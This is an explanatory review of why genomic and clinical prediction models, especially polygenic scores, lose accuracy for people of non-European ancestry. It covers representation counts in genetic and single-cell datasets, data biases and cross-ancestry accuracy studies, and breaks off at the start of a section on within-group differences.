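# Why clinical, genomic and biometric models work less well for people of non-European descent, and whether better data is enough

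## Background: populations, models and what correcting the data means

Researchers built many predictive models in medicine, genetics and face recognition mostly from data on people of European descent, and many of these models are less accurate for other people. An obvious remedy is to collect more data from those people, but whether that works depends on why the accuracy differs.

Lu, Stalter and colleagues (2026) provide a typical case in *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index*. They combined the results of earlier genetic studies of five ancestry groups into a single score that predicts body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) from DNA. They tested the score on 158,743 participants in All of Us, a US government research programme that collects genomes and health records. It accounted for 9.88% of the variation in BMI among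 people of European ancestry and 2.60% among people of African ancestry. Would more African data close that gap?

| Ancestry group | People in the genetic studies (up to) | Variation in BMI explained |
|---|---|---|
| European | 1,666,000 | 9.88% |
| East Asian | 266,000 | 6.46% |
| African | 140,000 | 2.60% |
| Admixed American | 58,000 | 7.79% |
| South Asian | 43,000 | 7.23% |

Lu and colleagues call larger studies of underrepresented populations crucial, and 140,000 people is less than a tenth of the European total. But the score's performance does not consistently rise with sample size. It performs nearly three times as well for South Asians as for people of African ancestry, with under a third of the data. Genes also do not seem to matter less for BMI in the African group. In *Inclusion of a multi-ancestry polygenic risk score*, Lauer, Stalter and colleagues (2026) estimated that common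 variants account for about 29% of the variation in that group, the highest figure of any group, compared with 19% in East Asians. A better score could therefore capture much more of the genetic variation in the African group, and sample size alone does not explain why this one fails to.

### Descent, ancestry and race

"Descent" is the loosest term in this field. It covers any grouping of people by supposed common origin, including clans and castes. The National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023), which a committee of 17 specialists wrote for the US National Institutes of Health, distinguishes the narrower terms. A person's genetic ancestry is the set of paths through their family tree by which they inherited DNA from particular ancestors. It is much smaller than their genealogy, because most of their remote ancestors passed no DNA down to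 them. It also has no natural starting date. People in Europe today trace much of their ancestry to central Asia and the Middle East 8,000 years ago and, further back, to Africa. In studies, "European ancestry" usually means that a person's ancestors lived in Europe before the colonial migrations of the past 600 years.

Researchers measure how similar people's genomes are rather than observing those paths directly. They then draw boundaries around clusters of similar people and give each cluster a name, often a continent's. LoTempio (2026) argues in *The Subtle Crisis* that even the tidiness of these clusters is due in large part to public reference collections recruiting from a small number of named populations, and that the gaps between clusters are mostly where nobody sampled.

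Race and ethnicity are social classifications. The National Academies define race as a system for classifying and ranking people by beliefs about shared ancestry and innate similarity, and ethnicity as a system based on claims of shared, largely cultural heritage. Datasets usually record both as categories that someone selected on a form.

Self-reported race and ethnicity overlap only loosely with genetic ancestry. Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) compared the two in 230,016 people in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*. Participants who identified as Black or African American had on average 82.7% African and 14.3% European ancestry, and 483 of them had at least half European ancestry. Among Hispanic participants, average African ancestry ranged from 3.9% in New Mexico to 31.5% in New York. Differences within race and ethnicity groups accounted for 93.4%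 of the genetic variance in the sample.

So a US study that compares Black with white patients and a genetic study that compares African with European ancestry measure different things. The patient study picks up the effects of being Black in American healthcare, such as worse access to care or a sensor that works poorly on dark skin, as well as any genetic difference. The genetic study groups people by genome, and its "African" group may include people who share little of that experience. Lu and colleagues' African-ancestry data came partly from Uganda and South Africa, although about 85% came from US veterans. The size of the group also depends on the definition. In Lauer and colleagues' cohort of 40,205 Americans, 7,735 people identify as Black and non-Hispanic, while a genetic classifier places 9,134 in the African-ancestry group.

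Grouping people by their genomes does not remove social differences either. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* that ancestry correlates with income, exposure to racism and access to care. They cite a study of African Americans in which 30 diseases correlated significantly with ancestry. For 28 of them, people genetically closer to African populations had more diagnoses. Genes are unlikely to explain such a uniform pattern, because there is little evidence that some populations carry more harmful variants than others. The National Academies tell geneticists not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation, and to measure environmental exposures directly where they can.

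### How a model learns and how researchers score it

Most of the models discussed here are supervised. Developers supply many examples, each with inputs and a label (the outcome to predict), and a procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible on average. Lauer and colleagues built one to predict weight gain. The inputs were age, sex, BMI, insurance type, diagnoses, laboratory results and the genetic score described above. The label was whether a person's weight rose by 10% or more over two years, which happened to 9.5% of the cohort. The procedure added small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained the model on 60% of the people and tested it on the other 40%.

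Because the fit is an average over all examples, it worsens very little when the model fits a group with few examples badly. The procedure also treats the label as the truth, whatever the label records.

Accuracy can be measured in several ways, and a gap between groups on one measure may not appear on another. For outcomes that vary by degree, researchers usually report the variance explained, or R squared. *An introduction to polygenic scores* (Klinkhammer, Mayr and Maj, 2026) gives its most common definition as the squared correlation between prediction and outcome. A correlation of 0.3 gives an R squared of 9%, and halving the correlation to 0.15 reduces R squared to about 2%. Lu and colleagues report the gain over a model that already contains age, sex and ten summary measures of ancestry. Even their best figure is modest in practice. BMI in All of Us has a standard deviation of about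 7 points. A score that explains 10% of the variance cuts the typical error to roughly 6.6 points, and one that explains 2.6% cuts it to 6.9. R squared also depends on the other factors that affect the trait. If BMI varies more in one group for reasons unrelated to genes, R squared will be lower there even when the score captures the genetic part equally well.

The usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it. For example, suppose two patients with a disease have predicted risks of 30% and 10%, and two without it have predicted risks of 20% and 5%. The patient with the disease has the higher predicted risk in three of the four possible pairings of a patient with the disease and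 one without, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and the weight-gain model reached 0.705.

AUC depends only on the rank order of predicted risks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an ovarian cancer model with an AUC of 0.91. If all its predicted risks were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but doctors who followed the model would advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery. The model would be poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks would not match the rate at which the outcome occurs. Calibration can also differ between groups. If a model gives 200 people in each of two groups a 10% risk, and 20 people in one group and 40 in the other fall ill, it is well calibrated for the first group but understates the risk by half for the second, even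 though it may rank people equally well in both. Rescaling the second group's predictions could correct this without retraining the model.

Error rates can be calculated once someone sets a threshold for action. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it whom the model flags. When Lauer and colleagues flagged the fifth of people with the highest predicted risk, the false negative rate was 58.1% and the false positive rate was 17.7%. In a cohort of 1,000 with 95 gainers, that means catching 40, missing 55 and flagging 160 people who did not gain. The percentage of correct classifications is a poor guide here, because it rises from 78.5% to 90.2% if the model flags only the top 1%, even though the model then misses 96% of gainers.

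A subgroup gap is the difference in a model's performance between two groups on one stated measure. The claim that a model is "less accurate" for a group is hard to check, and even harder to act on, without a stated measure.

### From association study to polygenic score

Lu and colleagues' score is based on genome-wide association studies (GWAS). The *Genome-Wide Association Studies Fact Sheet* from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) describes the basic design. Researchers take DNA from people with a disease and from similar people without it, scan many variable positions in the genome and look for variants that are more common in the people with the disease. For a trait like BMI, they instead test whether each extra copy of a variant is associated with a higher or lower value. The result is a long list of variants, each with an estimated effect per copy.

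A variant on the list may have no effect itself but be correlated with a nearby variant that has one, because people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium, and it differs between populations.

A polygenic score, also called a polygenic risk score, adds the effects up. For person *i*,

PGSᵢ = Σⱼ βⱼ xᵢⱼ

where βⱼ is the estimated effect of one copy of variant *j* and xᵢⱼ is the number of copies that the person carries: 0, 1 or 2. Take three variants with effects of +0.09, +0.04 and −0.02 BMI points per copy, which is about the size of real single-variant effects on BMI. Someone with two copies of the first and one of each of the others scores 2 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.04 + 1 × (−0.02) = 0.20. Someone with none of the first, one of the second and two of the third scores 0 + 0.04 − 0.04 = 0. Actual scores run to thousands or millions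 of variants.

Now suppose the first variant is only a marker, and in another population it occurs with the causal variant less often, so each copy is associated with only 0.03 extra points. Someone in that population with the same variants as the first person should have a total of 0.08, but their score is still 0.20.

Lu and colleagues computed one such score from each ancestry group's studies, then fitted weights to combine the five. The European score received the largest weight because the European studies had by far the most statistical power. They yielded 5,875 variants, compared with 945 from the African studies and 79 from the South Asian ones. Much of the combined score's accuracy for South Asians must therefore come from data on other ancestry groups.

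### What can be wrong with the data

Representation bias is a shortage of data from some groups relative to others. A shift in the inputs is a difference in how common particular input values are, as when one hospital's patients are older than another's, while the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same. In conditional distribution shift, that relationship differs between groups, as with the marker worth 0.09 points in one population and 0.03 in another.

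Label bias is systematic error in the outcome that a model learns to predict, for example when developers use the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient is. Measurement bias is error in the model's inputs that is larger for some groups, for example when a sensor is less accurate on dark skin.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give examples from medical imaging. Patients in one place may reach the ultrasound scanner at a later stage of disease than patients in another because referral policies differ. Software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports may work less well in some languages than in others. A model with no error on such data would reproduce the fault. They add that different faults may need different remedies.

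### Three claims about better data

"Debiasing" the data means changing the training set by adding real or synthetic examples, or by rebalancing, reweighting or relabelling existing ones. The claim that better data would solve the problem could therefore refer to any of these changes, and evidence that one works is not evidence that the others do.

The most common claim is that adding people from the badly served group will close the gap. A correlation between a group's share of the data and its accuracy is weak support for this, as the BMI table shows. A better test would add people from that group in one run and the same number from the well-served group in another. The claim gains support if only the first run narrows the gap, and fails if accuracy levels off while the gap is still open. *Polygenic risk score translation across diverse populations*, a 2026 review, reports that larger and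 more diverse studies have improved BMI prediction outside European populations. But it also reports that portability (how well a model keeps its accuracy in people unlike those it was built on) depends on more than genetic distance, and that traits with strong environmental and social components may stay hard to predict equitably. LoTempio objects that recruiting more people from the same pre-named populations, on the same terms, would only enlarge a collection organised around the wrong categories.

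A separate proposal is to balance the groups. If proportions matter, a developer could help the smaller group without recruiting anyone, either by giving its data more weight or by discarding some of the larger group's data. Researchers can test this by keeping the total number of examples fixed and varying each group's share. If the smaller group's accuracy barely changes, its share was not the problem. They also need to look at each group's results, not just the difference between them, because a gap can close when results get worse for the better-served group. Jones and Glocker note this "levelling down" in work on fairness methods.

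Correcting labels changes what the model learns to predict without changing who is in the data or in what proportions. In eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with a patient characteristic, Jones and Glocker relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as healthy, trained models on the result and tested them against the correct labels. Where the images made group membership easy to detect, as chest X-rays do for sex, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group. Where membership was hard to detect, they found no significant loss, because a model that cannot tell the groups apart applies what it learned from the correctly labelled group to both. Adding more patients with the same labelling errors would not have helped. Jones and Glocker could detect the damage only because they had the correct labels. A developer who tests against labels with the same errors may see no gap, so evidence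 on whether correcting labels helps has to come from an independently measured outcome.

Adding patients, reweighting the data or perfecting the diagnoses would not correct a faulty sensor's readings, so the repair may have to start with the device.

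## Surveys of who is in the data

The case for more diverse data starts with counts of who is in existing datasets. In genetics, every major count since 2009 has found that most of the data comes from people of European ancestry. But published estimates of their share range from 78% to 96%, and they rise and fall too quickly for recruitment alone to explain.

### Participants in genetic association studies

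Nearly all the figures come from the GWAS Catalog, a public record of association studies maintained by NHGRI and the European Bioinformatics Institute. Its curators copy each study's sample sizes and ancestry descriptions from the published paper. Need and Goldstein (2009) made the first count in *Next generation disparities in human genomics* and found that 96% of participants were of European ancestry, as Corpas, Pius and colleagues (2024) recount in *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge*. By 2016 the catalogue covered 2,511 studies and 35 million samples. Alice Popejoy and Stephanie Fullerton found that 81% of those samples came from people of European ancestry, as Ross (2016) reported in *Among the Multitude*. Most of the fall in the European share came from studies in Asia. People of African, Latino or Indigenous ancestry still supplied less than 4% of the samples, according to the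 University of Washington School of Public Health's *Researchers Call Out Lack of Diversity in Human Genome Studies* (2016).

Recent figures usually come from the GWAS Diversity Monitor, a website that tracks the catalogue's contents. Corpas and colleagues report a European share of 94.48% in September 2024. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* by Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues (2026) gives the newest figure, 90.53% in mid-2025.

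These figures count a person once for every study that uses their data, not once overall, and geneticists use some people's data in many studies. For 2021, the monitor showed 3,675.9 million participants in the United Kingdom, which had 67 million inhabitants. Much of the repetition comes from UK Biobank, a health research database, especially from its roughly 425,000 White British volunteers.

Counting the same people repeatedly can change the percentages a lot. Suppose geneticists recruited 800,000 Europeans and 200,000 other people, then used each European's data in ten studies and everyone else's in two. The catalogue would show 8 million European participants and 400,000 others, making the European share 95%, although only 80% of the people were European. Repeat counting may also explain why the reported share changes so quickly. Corpas and colleagues give 86.5% for 2023, so the share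 would have had to rise by eight points in a year and then fall by four. A large batch of studies on one cohort could cause changes that fast. Corpas and colleagues add that repeat counting may make diversity look worse than it is, because the number of genomes from other populations is growing.

Some writers also report the figures as shares of studies. A share of studies would differ from a share of participants, because it counts a study of 500 people the same as a study of 500,000. Landry (2018) gives the 2016 result as 81% of genome-wide association studies. Corpas and colleagues describe the 2009 result as a share of studies in their text and as a share of participants in their chart.

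The ancestry mix of participants also varies by stage of research. A typical study scans the genome in one sample (discovery) and then checks the strongest results in another (replication). Mills and Rahal (2019), in *A scientometric review of genome-wide association studies*, found that Europeans made up 86.03% of discovery participants but 76.69% of replication participants, while the Asian share rose from 9.92% to 17.97%. Polygenic scores usually take their effect estimates from the discovery stage, where participants are less diverse.

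Counting associations would produce yet another result. In the studies behind the BMI score, the African data yielded nearly twice as many variants per participant as the European data.

Someone building a polygenic score needs to know how many different people from a population took part in studies of that trait, which a percentage for the whole catalogue doesn't show. The percentage can also be low even when data have been collected. UK Biobank includes about 35,000 people whom researchers label non-European, but analysts regularly leave them out, although including them would require no new recruitment. A technical reason for leaving them out is that if a sample mixes populations that differ both in a variant's frequency and, for some unrelated reason, in the trait, the variant can appear to affect the trait when it doesn't. Need and Goldstein mention such population structure, weaker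 linkage disequilibrium in African populations and the distribution of research funding as reasons for the concentration on Europeans.

Broad categories hide further gaps. Corpas and colleagues report that Europeans make up 63.6% of the people in studies covered by PharmGKB, a database of how genetic variants affect drug responses. East Asians make up 28.1%, but Central and South Asians only 2.2%. A single "Asian" category would show 30% and hide the database's largest shortfall relative to world population. Similarly, African Americans and Afro-Caribbeans (2.1%) outnumber people from sub-Saharan Africa (1.6%).

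### Tumours, tissues and single cells

Polygenic scores use inherited variants. Other models learn from molecules in a tissue sample, which can show, for example, which genes are active in a tumour. Biologists use the term "omics data" for both genome data and large-scale measurements of such molecules.

Three collections supply much of the data for cancer research. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) holds data on adult tumours, TARGET on childhood cancers, and GTEx on gene activity in non-diseased tissue. *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups* (Li and Cui, 2026) gives the European-ancestry share as 83.3% in TCGA, 69.7% in TARGET and 85% in GTEx, without explaining how the figures were calculated. Landry cites an earlier count of 5,729 TCGA tumours by race, in which 77% came from white patients, 12% from Black patients and 3% from Asian patients. Excluding the 8% unaccounted for would raise the white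 share to 84%, so the two TCGA figures may differ more because of how each count treated patients with no recorded race than because one uses ancestry and the other race.

Newer collections record gene activity one cell at a time. Researchers combine these measurements into atlases, or reference maps of the body's cell types. In *Are different populations fairly represented in single-cell omic atlases?*, Yang, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) surveyed three of them: the Human Cell Atlas (mostly healthy tissue), the Human Tumor Atlas Network, and PsychAD (brain samples). They chose these three because many other datasets contain many cells from very few donors, as Huang, Saravanan and colleagues explain in a prize entry, *Are Populations Fairly Represented in sc-Omics?*

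Researchers searched the data files of every available Human Cell Atlas project for each donor's ethnicity. Where the files didn't give it, they checked the linked papers and supplements. They sorted the labels they found into broad groups, but 69.9% of the samples still had no label.

| | Human Cell Atlas | Human Tumor Atlas Network | PsychAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 10,125 | 1,959 | 1,494 |
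| No ancestry label | 69.9% | 12.3% | 0.6% |
| European | 56.5% | 78.3% | 65.9% |
| African | 10.4% | 17.3% | 22.6% |
| Asian | 21.1% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Latino | 6.2% | 2.0% | 9.0% |

The percentages for the first two atlases are shares of labelled samples. Those for PsychAD are shares of all samples, but this makes little difference because so few PsychAD samples lack a label. The percentages also vary widely between tissues. In the Human Cell Atlas, 82.9% of labelled skin samples came from Europeans, compared with 39.2% of labelled gut samples, slightly less than the share from Asians.

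Yang and colleagues conclude that the Human Cell Atlas overrepresents Europeans sixfold. They compare the European share of the atlas, 56.5%, with the 9.4% of the world's population that lives in Europe. But many people of European descent live elsewhere. Landry puts the worldwide share of people of European descent at just under 16%, which would lower the overrepresentation to about three and a half times. The comparison for Latinos has a similar fault. Its reference figure of 13.6% equals the combined population share of North America, South America and Oceania, so it includes white Americans and Australians. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their global reference is an oversimplification.

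They also calculated how much the missing labels could change the result. The European share would be 87% if all 7,082 unlabelled samples came from Europeans and 17.0% if none did. They point out that even 17.0% exceeds 9.4%, but it only just exceeds 16%. Nobody would expect the 17.0% case to be true, and a European majority remains likely, but the exact size of the excess is unknown.

The comparison of tumour samples with US cancer patients has a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues estimated each group's expected share of patients by dividing its cancer rate per 100,000 people by the sum of all the groups' rates, without accounting for the size of each group. If all five groups had the same cancer rate, this method would give each an expected share of one fifth, although white Americans far outnumber the others. So this calculation does not support their finding that Europeans are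 overrepresented in every cancer type. But the Latino share of 2.0% is low by almost any standard, since about a fifth of Americans are Hispanic.

### Papers that do not report ancestry

The missing labels in the Human Cell Atlas may be part of a wider pattern. In *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI*, Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues (2026) examined how often omics papers describe the people studied. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for human studies from 2015 to 2024 in five fields, and took up to 350 top-ranked abstracts per field in each of three periods. Removing incomplete records and duplicates left 4,514. A program searched each title and abstract for phrases such as "European ancestry" or "participants from" a named place.

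The survey found ancestry or ethnicity in 2.7% of the papers and geographic origin in 4.5% (the abstract gives 2.5%). Genomics papers mentioned ancestry most often, at 6.0%. The rate was 1.0% in proteomics, the study of proteins, and 0.6% in transcriptomics, the study of gene activity, which supplies the single-cell atlases.

These rates are underestimates, as Rosen-Zvi and colleagues say. Many papers describe their participants only in the full text, and the program also missed most of what the abstracts contained. When human readers checked 40 papers for five characteristics each, the program had detected 12.5% of the reported characteristics that the readers found. The published error rates imply that the readers found 16 among 200 judgements, and that the program detected two of these and wrongly flagged four others. The average reporting rate across the five characteristics would then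 be nearer 8% than 3%, which is still low, but the check was small. The search of the Human Cell Atlas is stronger evidence that the information is missing, because Yang and colleagues also read the papers and supplements.

Researchers sometimes leave out ancestry labels more from care than from neglect. Corpas and colleagues note that a growing share of genetic studies record no ancestry, which they attribute to researchers' increasing reluctance to use race or ethnicity as a proxy for it.

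### From a skewed dataset to a worse model

When a doctor looks up a patient's genetic variants in a database, a shortage of data can mean there is no answer. The enzyme encoded by *CYP2D6* helps to break down up to a quarter of commonly used drugs, and PharmGKB predicts from a person's variants how quickly they will break those drugs down. The prediction is "indeterminate" 35% of the time for sub-Saharan Africans and no more than 9% of the time for any other group, probably because too few studies have established what the variants common in Africa do.

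A model trained on the data may do better than that, because it can apply what it learned from one group to another, as the BMI score does for South Asians. It is unclear how far this holds for models of single cells. Several widely used ones, including scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation, were trained on pooled public datasets, and Yang and colleagues say that most such models use the Human Cell Atlas as a major source. This is a concern because earlier studies of immune cells found hundreds of genes whose activity differs with ancestry. But nobody has yet proved that any cell type or state exists only in particular populations, and a model that only has to tell a liver cell from a neuron might work equally well for everyone.

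Testing these models separately by donor ancestry would help settle the matter. Yang and colleagues say such a test is still needed, and Mount Sinai's *Single-Cell Atlases of the Human Body May Not Fairly Represent Global Populations* (2026) lists it among the team's next steps. The missing labels make it difficult, because only 3,043 samples in the Human Cell Atlas have one. About 190 of these came from Latino donors, spread over as many as 15 tissues, so comparing accuracy within one tissue would often rely on a handful of people.

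Researchers can recover some of the missing information from the samples themselves, because the sequences that show which genes are active also contain inherited variants. *Evaluating genetic-ancestry inference from single-cell RNA-seq data* proposes a way to compare methods that do this. These methods estimate genetic ancestry but can't recover a donor's race or ethnicity, which a developer would need to check for errors that arise from unequal care. Records of race and ethnicity may become scarcer in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), warns that removing race and ethnicity questions could speed up wider cuts to demographic data.

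## Accuracy tests of polygenic scores across ancestries

Geneticists have directly measured how much accuracy polygenic scores lose in ancestry groups that are poorly represented in the data, which counting participants can't show. They build scores from European data and compare how much of the variation in a trait each score explains in different ancestry groups.

### Comparisons between groups

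*Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities* (Martin, Kanai and colleagues, 2019) compared the accuracy of polygenic scores across ancestries for 17 body measurements and blood test results in UK Biobank. The scores explained 1.6 times as much variance in Europeans as in people of Hispanic or Latino ancestry. For the other groups, *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2019 paper's losses in accuracy relative to Europeans as 37% in South Asians, 50% in East Asians and 78% in people of African ancestry. An earlier manuscript of the 2019 paper has larger losses, including 80% for people of African ancestry.

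Such comparisons can mislead if each group comes from a different study. A score built in Britain may do badly in Japan because the participants' genomes differ, but also because researchers there recruited different kinds of people or measured the trait differently. Privé and colleagues (2022), in *Portability of 245 polygenic scores when derived from the UK Biobank*, trained and tested their scores only on UK Biobank participants, who all lived in the UK and whose DNA and health data were collected by one project. They built scores for 245 traits, about half of them diseases, from 391,124 people of UK ancestry. They sorted other participants into groups, mostly by genetic similarity to people born in particular countries.

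| Ancestry group (all UK residents) | Variance explained, relative to people of UK ancestry |
|---|---|
| Polish | 93.8% |
| Ashkenazi Jewish | 85.7% |
| Italian | 85.6% |
| Iranian | 72.2% |
| Indian | 64.7% |
| Chinese | 48.6% |
| Caribbean | 25.2% |
| Nigerian | 18.0% |

The loss of accuracy starts within Europe and grows roughly in proportion to genetic distance. A score that explains 10% of the variance in people of UK ancestry would, on average, explain about 1.8% in people of Nigerian ancestry. A second method of building the scores gave nearly the same percentages, so the choice of method is unlikely to be the cause of the loss.

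For some traits, accuracy is far from these averages. A single variant accounts for about 30% of the variation between people in bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice. The variant has a similar effect in every group, and the score's correlation with measured bilirubin was between 0.54 and 0.62 in every group except the Chinese group, where the important variants are rarer and the correlation was 0.42. The score for hair colour had a correlation of 0.42 in people of UK ancestry and no detectable correlation in the Chinese and Nigerian groups, probably because hair colour varies so little in those groups. For lipoprotein(a), a particle in the blood that raises the risk of heart disease, the best score's correlation was about 0.75 in people of UK ancestry and indistinguishable from zero in the Nigerian group.

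Scores for diseases may transfer less well than scores for measured traits. *Significant sparse polygenic risk scores across 813 traits in UK Biobank* (2022) reports that scores for measured traits kept about 56% of their predictive gain in South Asians, 47% in East Asians and 13% in people of African ancestry. For yes-or-no traits, such as diseases, almost none of the gain carried over to any of the three groups. These estimates are much less certain, because the three groups are small and contain few cases of most diseases.

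Polygenic scores for behavioural traits also transfer badly. Alemu and colleagues found that scores for substances in the blood kept 36% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry, while scores for cognition and education kept 12%. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (Saunders, Vrieze and Liu, 2026) tested smoking and drinking scores on 217,812 people in All of Us. Scores built on data from Europeans kept an average of 36.0% of their accuracy in people of mixed American ancestry, 22.5% in East Asians and 3.8% in people of African ancestry, even though one of the European samples contained 2.7 million people. For weekly drinking, a score built on data from 160,775 East Asians predicted drinking among East Asians far better than any other score did in any group. Most of its accuracy came from one variant in *ALDH2*, a gene involved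 in breaking down alcohol. The variant is common in East Asia and extremely rare elsewhere, so a European study could hardly detect its effect however many people it recruited.

### Accuracy as a continuous function of genetic distance

In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) estimated accuracy for each person rather than giving each group a single figure, which would hide any differences within the group. They trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 UK Biobank participants labelled white British, then applied the scores to the remaining UK Biobank participants and to 36,778 patients in ATLAS, a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles.

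To measure genetic distance, they ran a principal component analysis on the training genomes. This technique finds the directions along which a set of genomes differs most, and gives each person a coordinate on each direction. With the centre of the training sample at zero, person *i*'s genetic distance is the ordinary straight-line distance over the first 20 coordinates:

dᵢ = √(pcᵢ₁² + pcᵢ₂² + … + pcᵢ₂₀²)

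Accuracy is harder to define for one person, because a correlation needs many people. Ding and colleagues used the uncertainty in the score. Their method produces at least 500 sets of variant effects that are all plausible given the training data. Scoring a person with each set gives a spread of totals, which is wider if the person carries variants about which the training data contain little information. The estimated accuracy is

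rᵢ² = 1 − (variance of person *i*'s totals) ÷ (variance of genetic values between people)

where a genetic value is the true sum of a person's variant effects. If genetic values have a variance of 1 and one person's totals have a variance of 0.3, the accuracy for that person is 0.7.

In ATLAS, the correlation between genetic distance and this accuracy averaged −0.95 across the 84 traits. It was weakest for lipoprotein(a), at −0.71, because a few variants have such large effects on that trait that genome-wide distance predicts accuracy less well. Accuracy also fell within groups that geneticists usually treat as uniform. Among European Americans, scores were 14% less accurate for the tenth of people genetically furthest from the training sample than for the nearest tenth. Accuracy for that furthest tenth was about the same as for the nearest tenth of Hispanic and Latino Americans, and for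 height it was 0.71 in both groups.

Because of these overlaps, approving a score for one ancestry group and withholding it from another would deny it to some Hispanic patients for whom it works as well as it does for some Europeans. The boundaries between groups also depend on the software and reference genomes a researcher chooses, so the same person can be assigned to different groups. About 6% of ATLAS patients were assigned to no group. Estimated accuracy for height among them ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, too wide a range for an average to describe. In simulations, Ding and colleagues trained a score on people of Nigerian and Caribbean ancestry, and its accuracy also fell with genetic distance from the training population. Although the decline is continuous, scores trained on Europeans are much less accurate for the people genetically farthest from the training population, many of them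 of African ancestry, than for those closest to it.

The correlation of −0.95 between genetic distance and accuracy was calculated from genomes and the fitted model, without using anyone's measured height or cholesterol. Ding and colleagues show mathematically that if every variant has a small effect, the accuracy formula reduces to one minus a term that tracks genetic distance almost perfectly, so a strong correlation is largely built in. They also tested the pattern against measured height by dividing ATLAS patients into 20 bands by genetic distance and comparing the score with height in each band. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.92.

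The formula also assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone, so its result is an upper bound on accuracy. That result can be far too high, as it was for African Americans when the score predicted counts of neutrophils, the most common white blood cells. People of African ancestry have lower neutrophil counts on average, largely because of a variant called Duffy-null. The variant is so rare in white British people that it was left out of the training data. As a result, the score predicted higher-than-average counts for African Americans.

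### Errors in individual predictions

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, examined the error in each prediction. They ran association studies of 15 traits on 336,923 white British participants in UK Biobank and used the results to predict the same traits in 69,500 others. Their measure of genetic distance resembles the one above but uses 40 coordinates instead of 20 and is scaled so that the average person in the association study scores 1. Han Chinese people from Beijing average about 102, and Yoruba people from Ibadan in Nigeria average about 193.

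For height, the variance explained by the polygenic score showed the familiar decline across 250 bands of people grouped by genetic distance. But genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individual people's squared error (the square of the gap between predicted and actual height).

This is compatible with the correlation of −0.95, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose height has a variance of 1, and a score explains 20% of it in people near the training sample and 10% in an equal number of people far away. The average squared error is then 0.8 in the near group and 0.9 in the far group. Within each group, individual squared errors range from almost zero to several times the average, because the score doesn't capture most of the variation in height. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the variance of the squared errors is twice the square of their average. That is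 1.28 in the near group and 1.62 in the far group, which average 1.45. The difference between the two groups' average squared errors adds only 0.0025. Distance would therefore explain less than 0.2% of the variation in squared error, even though the score explains half as much of the variation in height in the far group.

Ding and colleagues estimated the expected error for a person at a given genetic distance, and Wang and colleagues measured the actual error in each person's prediction. Someone deciding whether a score is worth offering to a population needs the expected error. But a doctor can learn almost nothing from genetic distance about whether a particular patient's prediction is badly wrong.

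Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Townsend index, which measures material deprivation in the area where a person lives. Like genetic distance, it explained very little of the variation in individual error, between 0.02% and 0.53% depending on the trait, but it explained more than genetic distance did for most of the 15 traits. Average squared error rose steadily with deprivation for 11 of the 15. More non-genetic variation in deprived areas would also make errors larger, so this doesn't prove that the scores capture genetic effects less well in poorer people. But the results give no particular reason to treat genetic distance as the main predictor of individual error.

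The pattern also differed by trait. Accuracy for weight and body fat was highest at intermediate distances from the training sample. For white blood cell counts, the variance explained dropped almost to zero a short distance away, where the height score still worked well. To find out why, Wang and colleagues re-estimated the variants' effects in the part of the test sample closest to the training data. For lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, 31.7% of the variants in the score appeared to push the count in the opposite direction, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a blood fat with similar heritability. Estimates from a smaller sample are noisier, so some reversals are due to chance, but the gap between the two traits suggests that chance is not the only cause. Wang and colleagues propose that different diseases in different places and periods have changed which immune variants matter.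 This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the neutrophil example, where the score also failed because of a variant specific to some populations.

The choice of measure can even change whether accuracy appears to rise or fall with genetic distance. Squared errors for white blood cell count got smaller with distance, although the score explained almost none of the variance in the distant group. This can happen when a trait varies less in that group, because even a useless score then produces smaller errors.

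The results for type 2 diabetes were similarly surprising. Wang and colleagues flagged everyone whose score exceeded the 75th percentile of the training sample. At medium and large distances from that sample, precision (the share of flagged people who had diabetes) stayed roughly constant, while recall (the share of people with diabetes who were flagged) rose with distance. A fixed cut-off could produce this pattern even if the score were no more accurate. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 have diabetes, and the score is unrelated to the disease. If 250 people are flagged, about 25 of them will have diabetes. If scores run higher in a second population with the same size and number of cases, and 500 people are flagged, about 50 will have diabetes. Recall doubles and precision stays at 10%, although the score is useless in both populations. A hospital that looked only at recall could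 conclude that the score worked best for the people furthest from the training data.

### Differences within one ancestry group

If genetic distance alone explained the differences in accuracy, a score should work about equally well for everyone of the same ancestry. In *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (2020), Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues tested this on 337,536 white British participants in UK Biobank. They divided participants by sex, age or deprivation, and built each score from a sample that represented all the subgroups equally.

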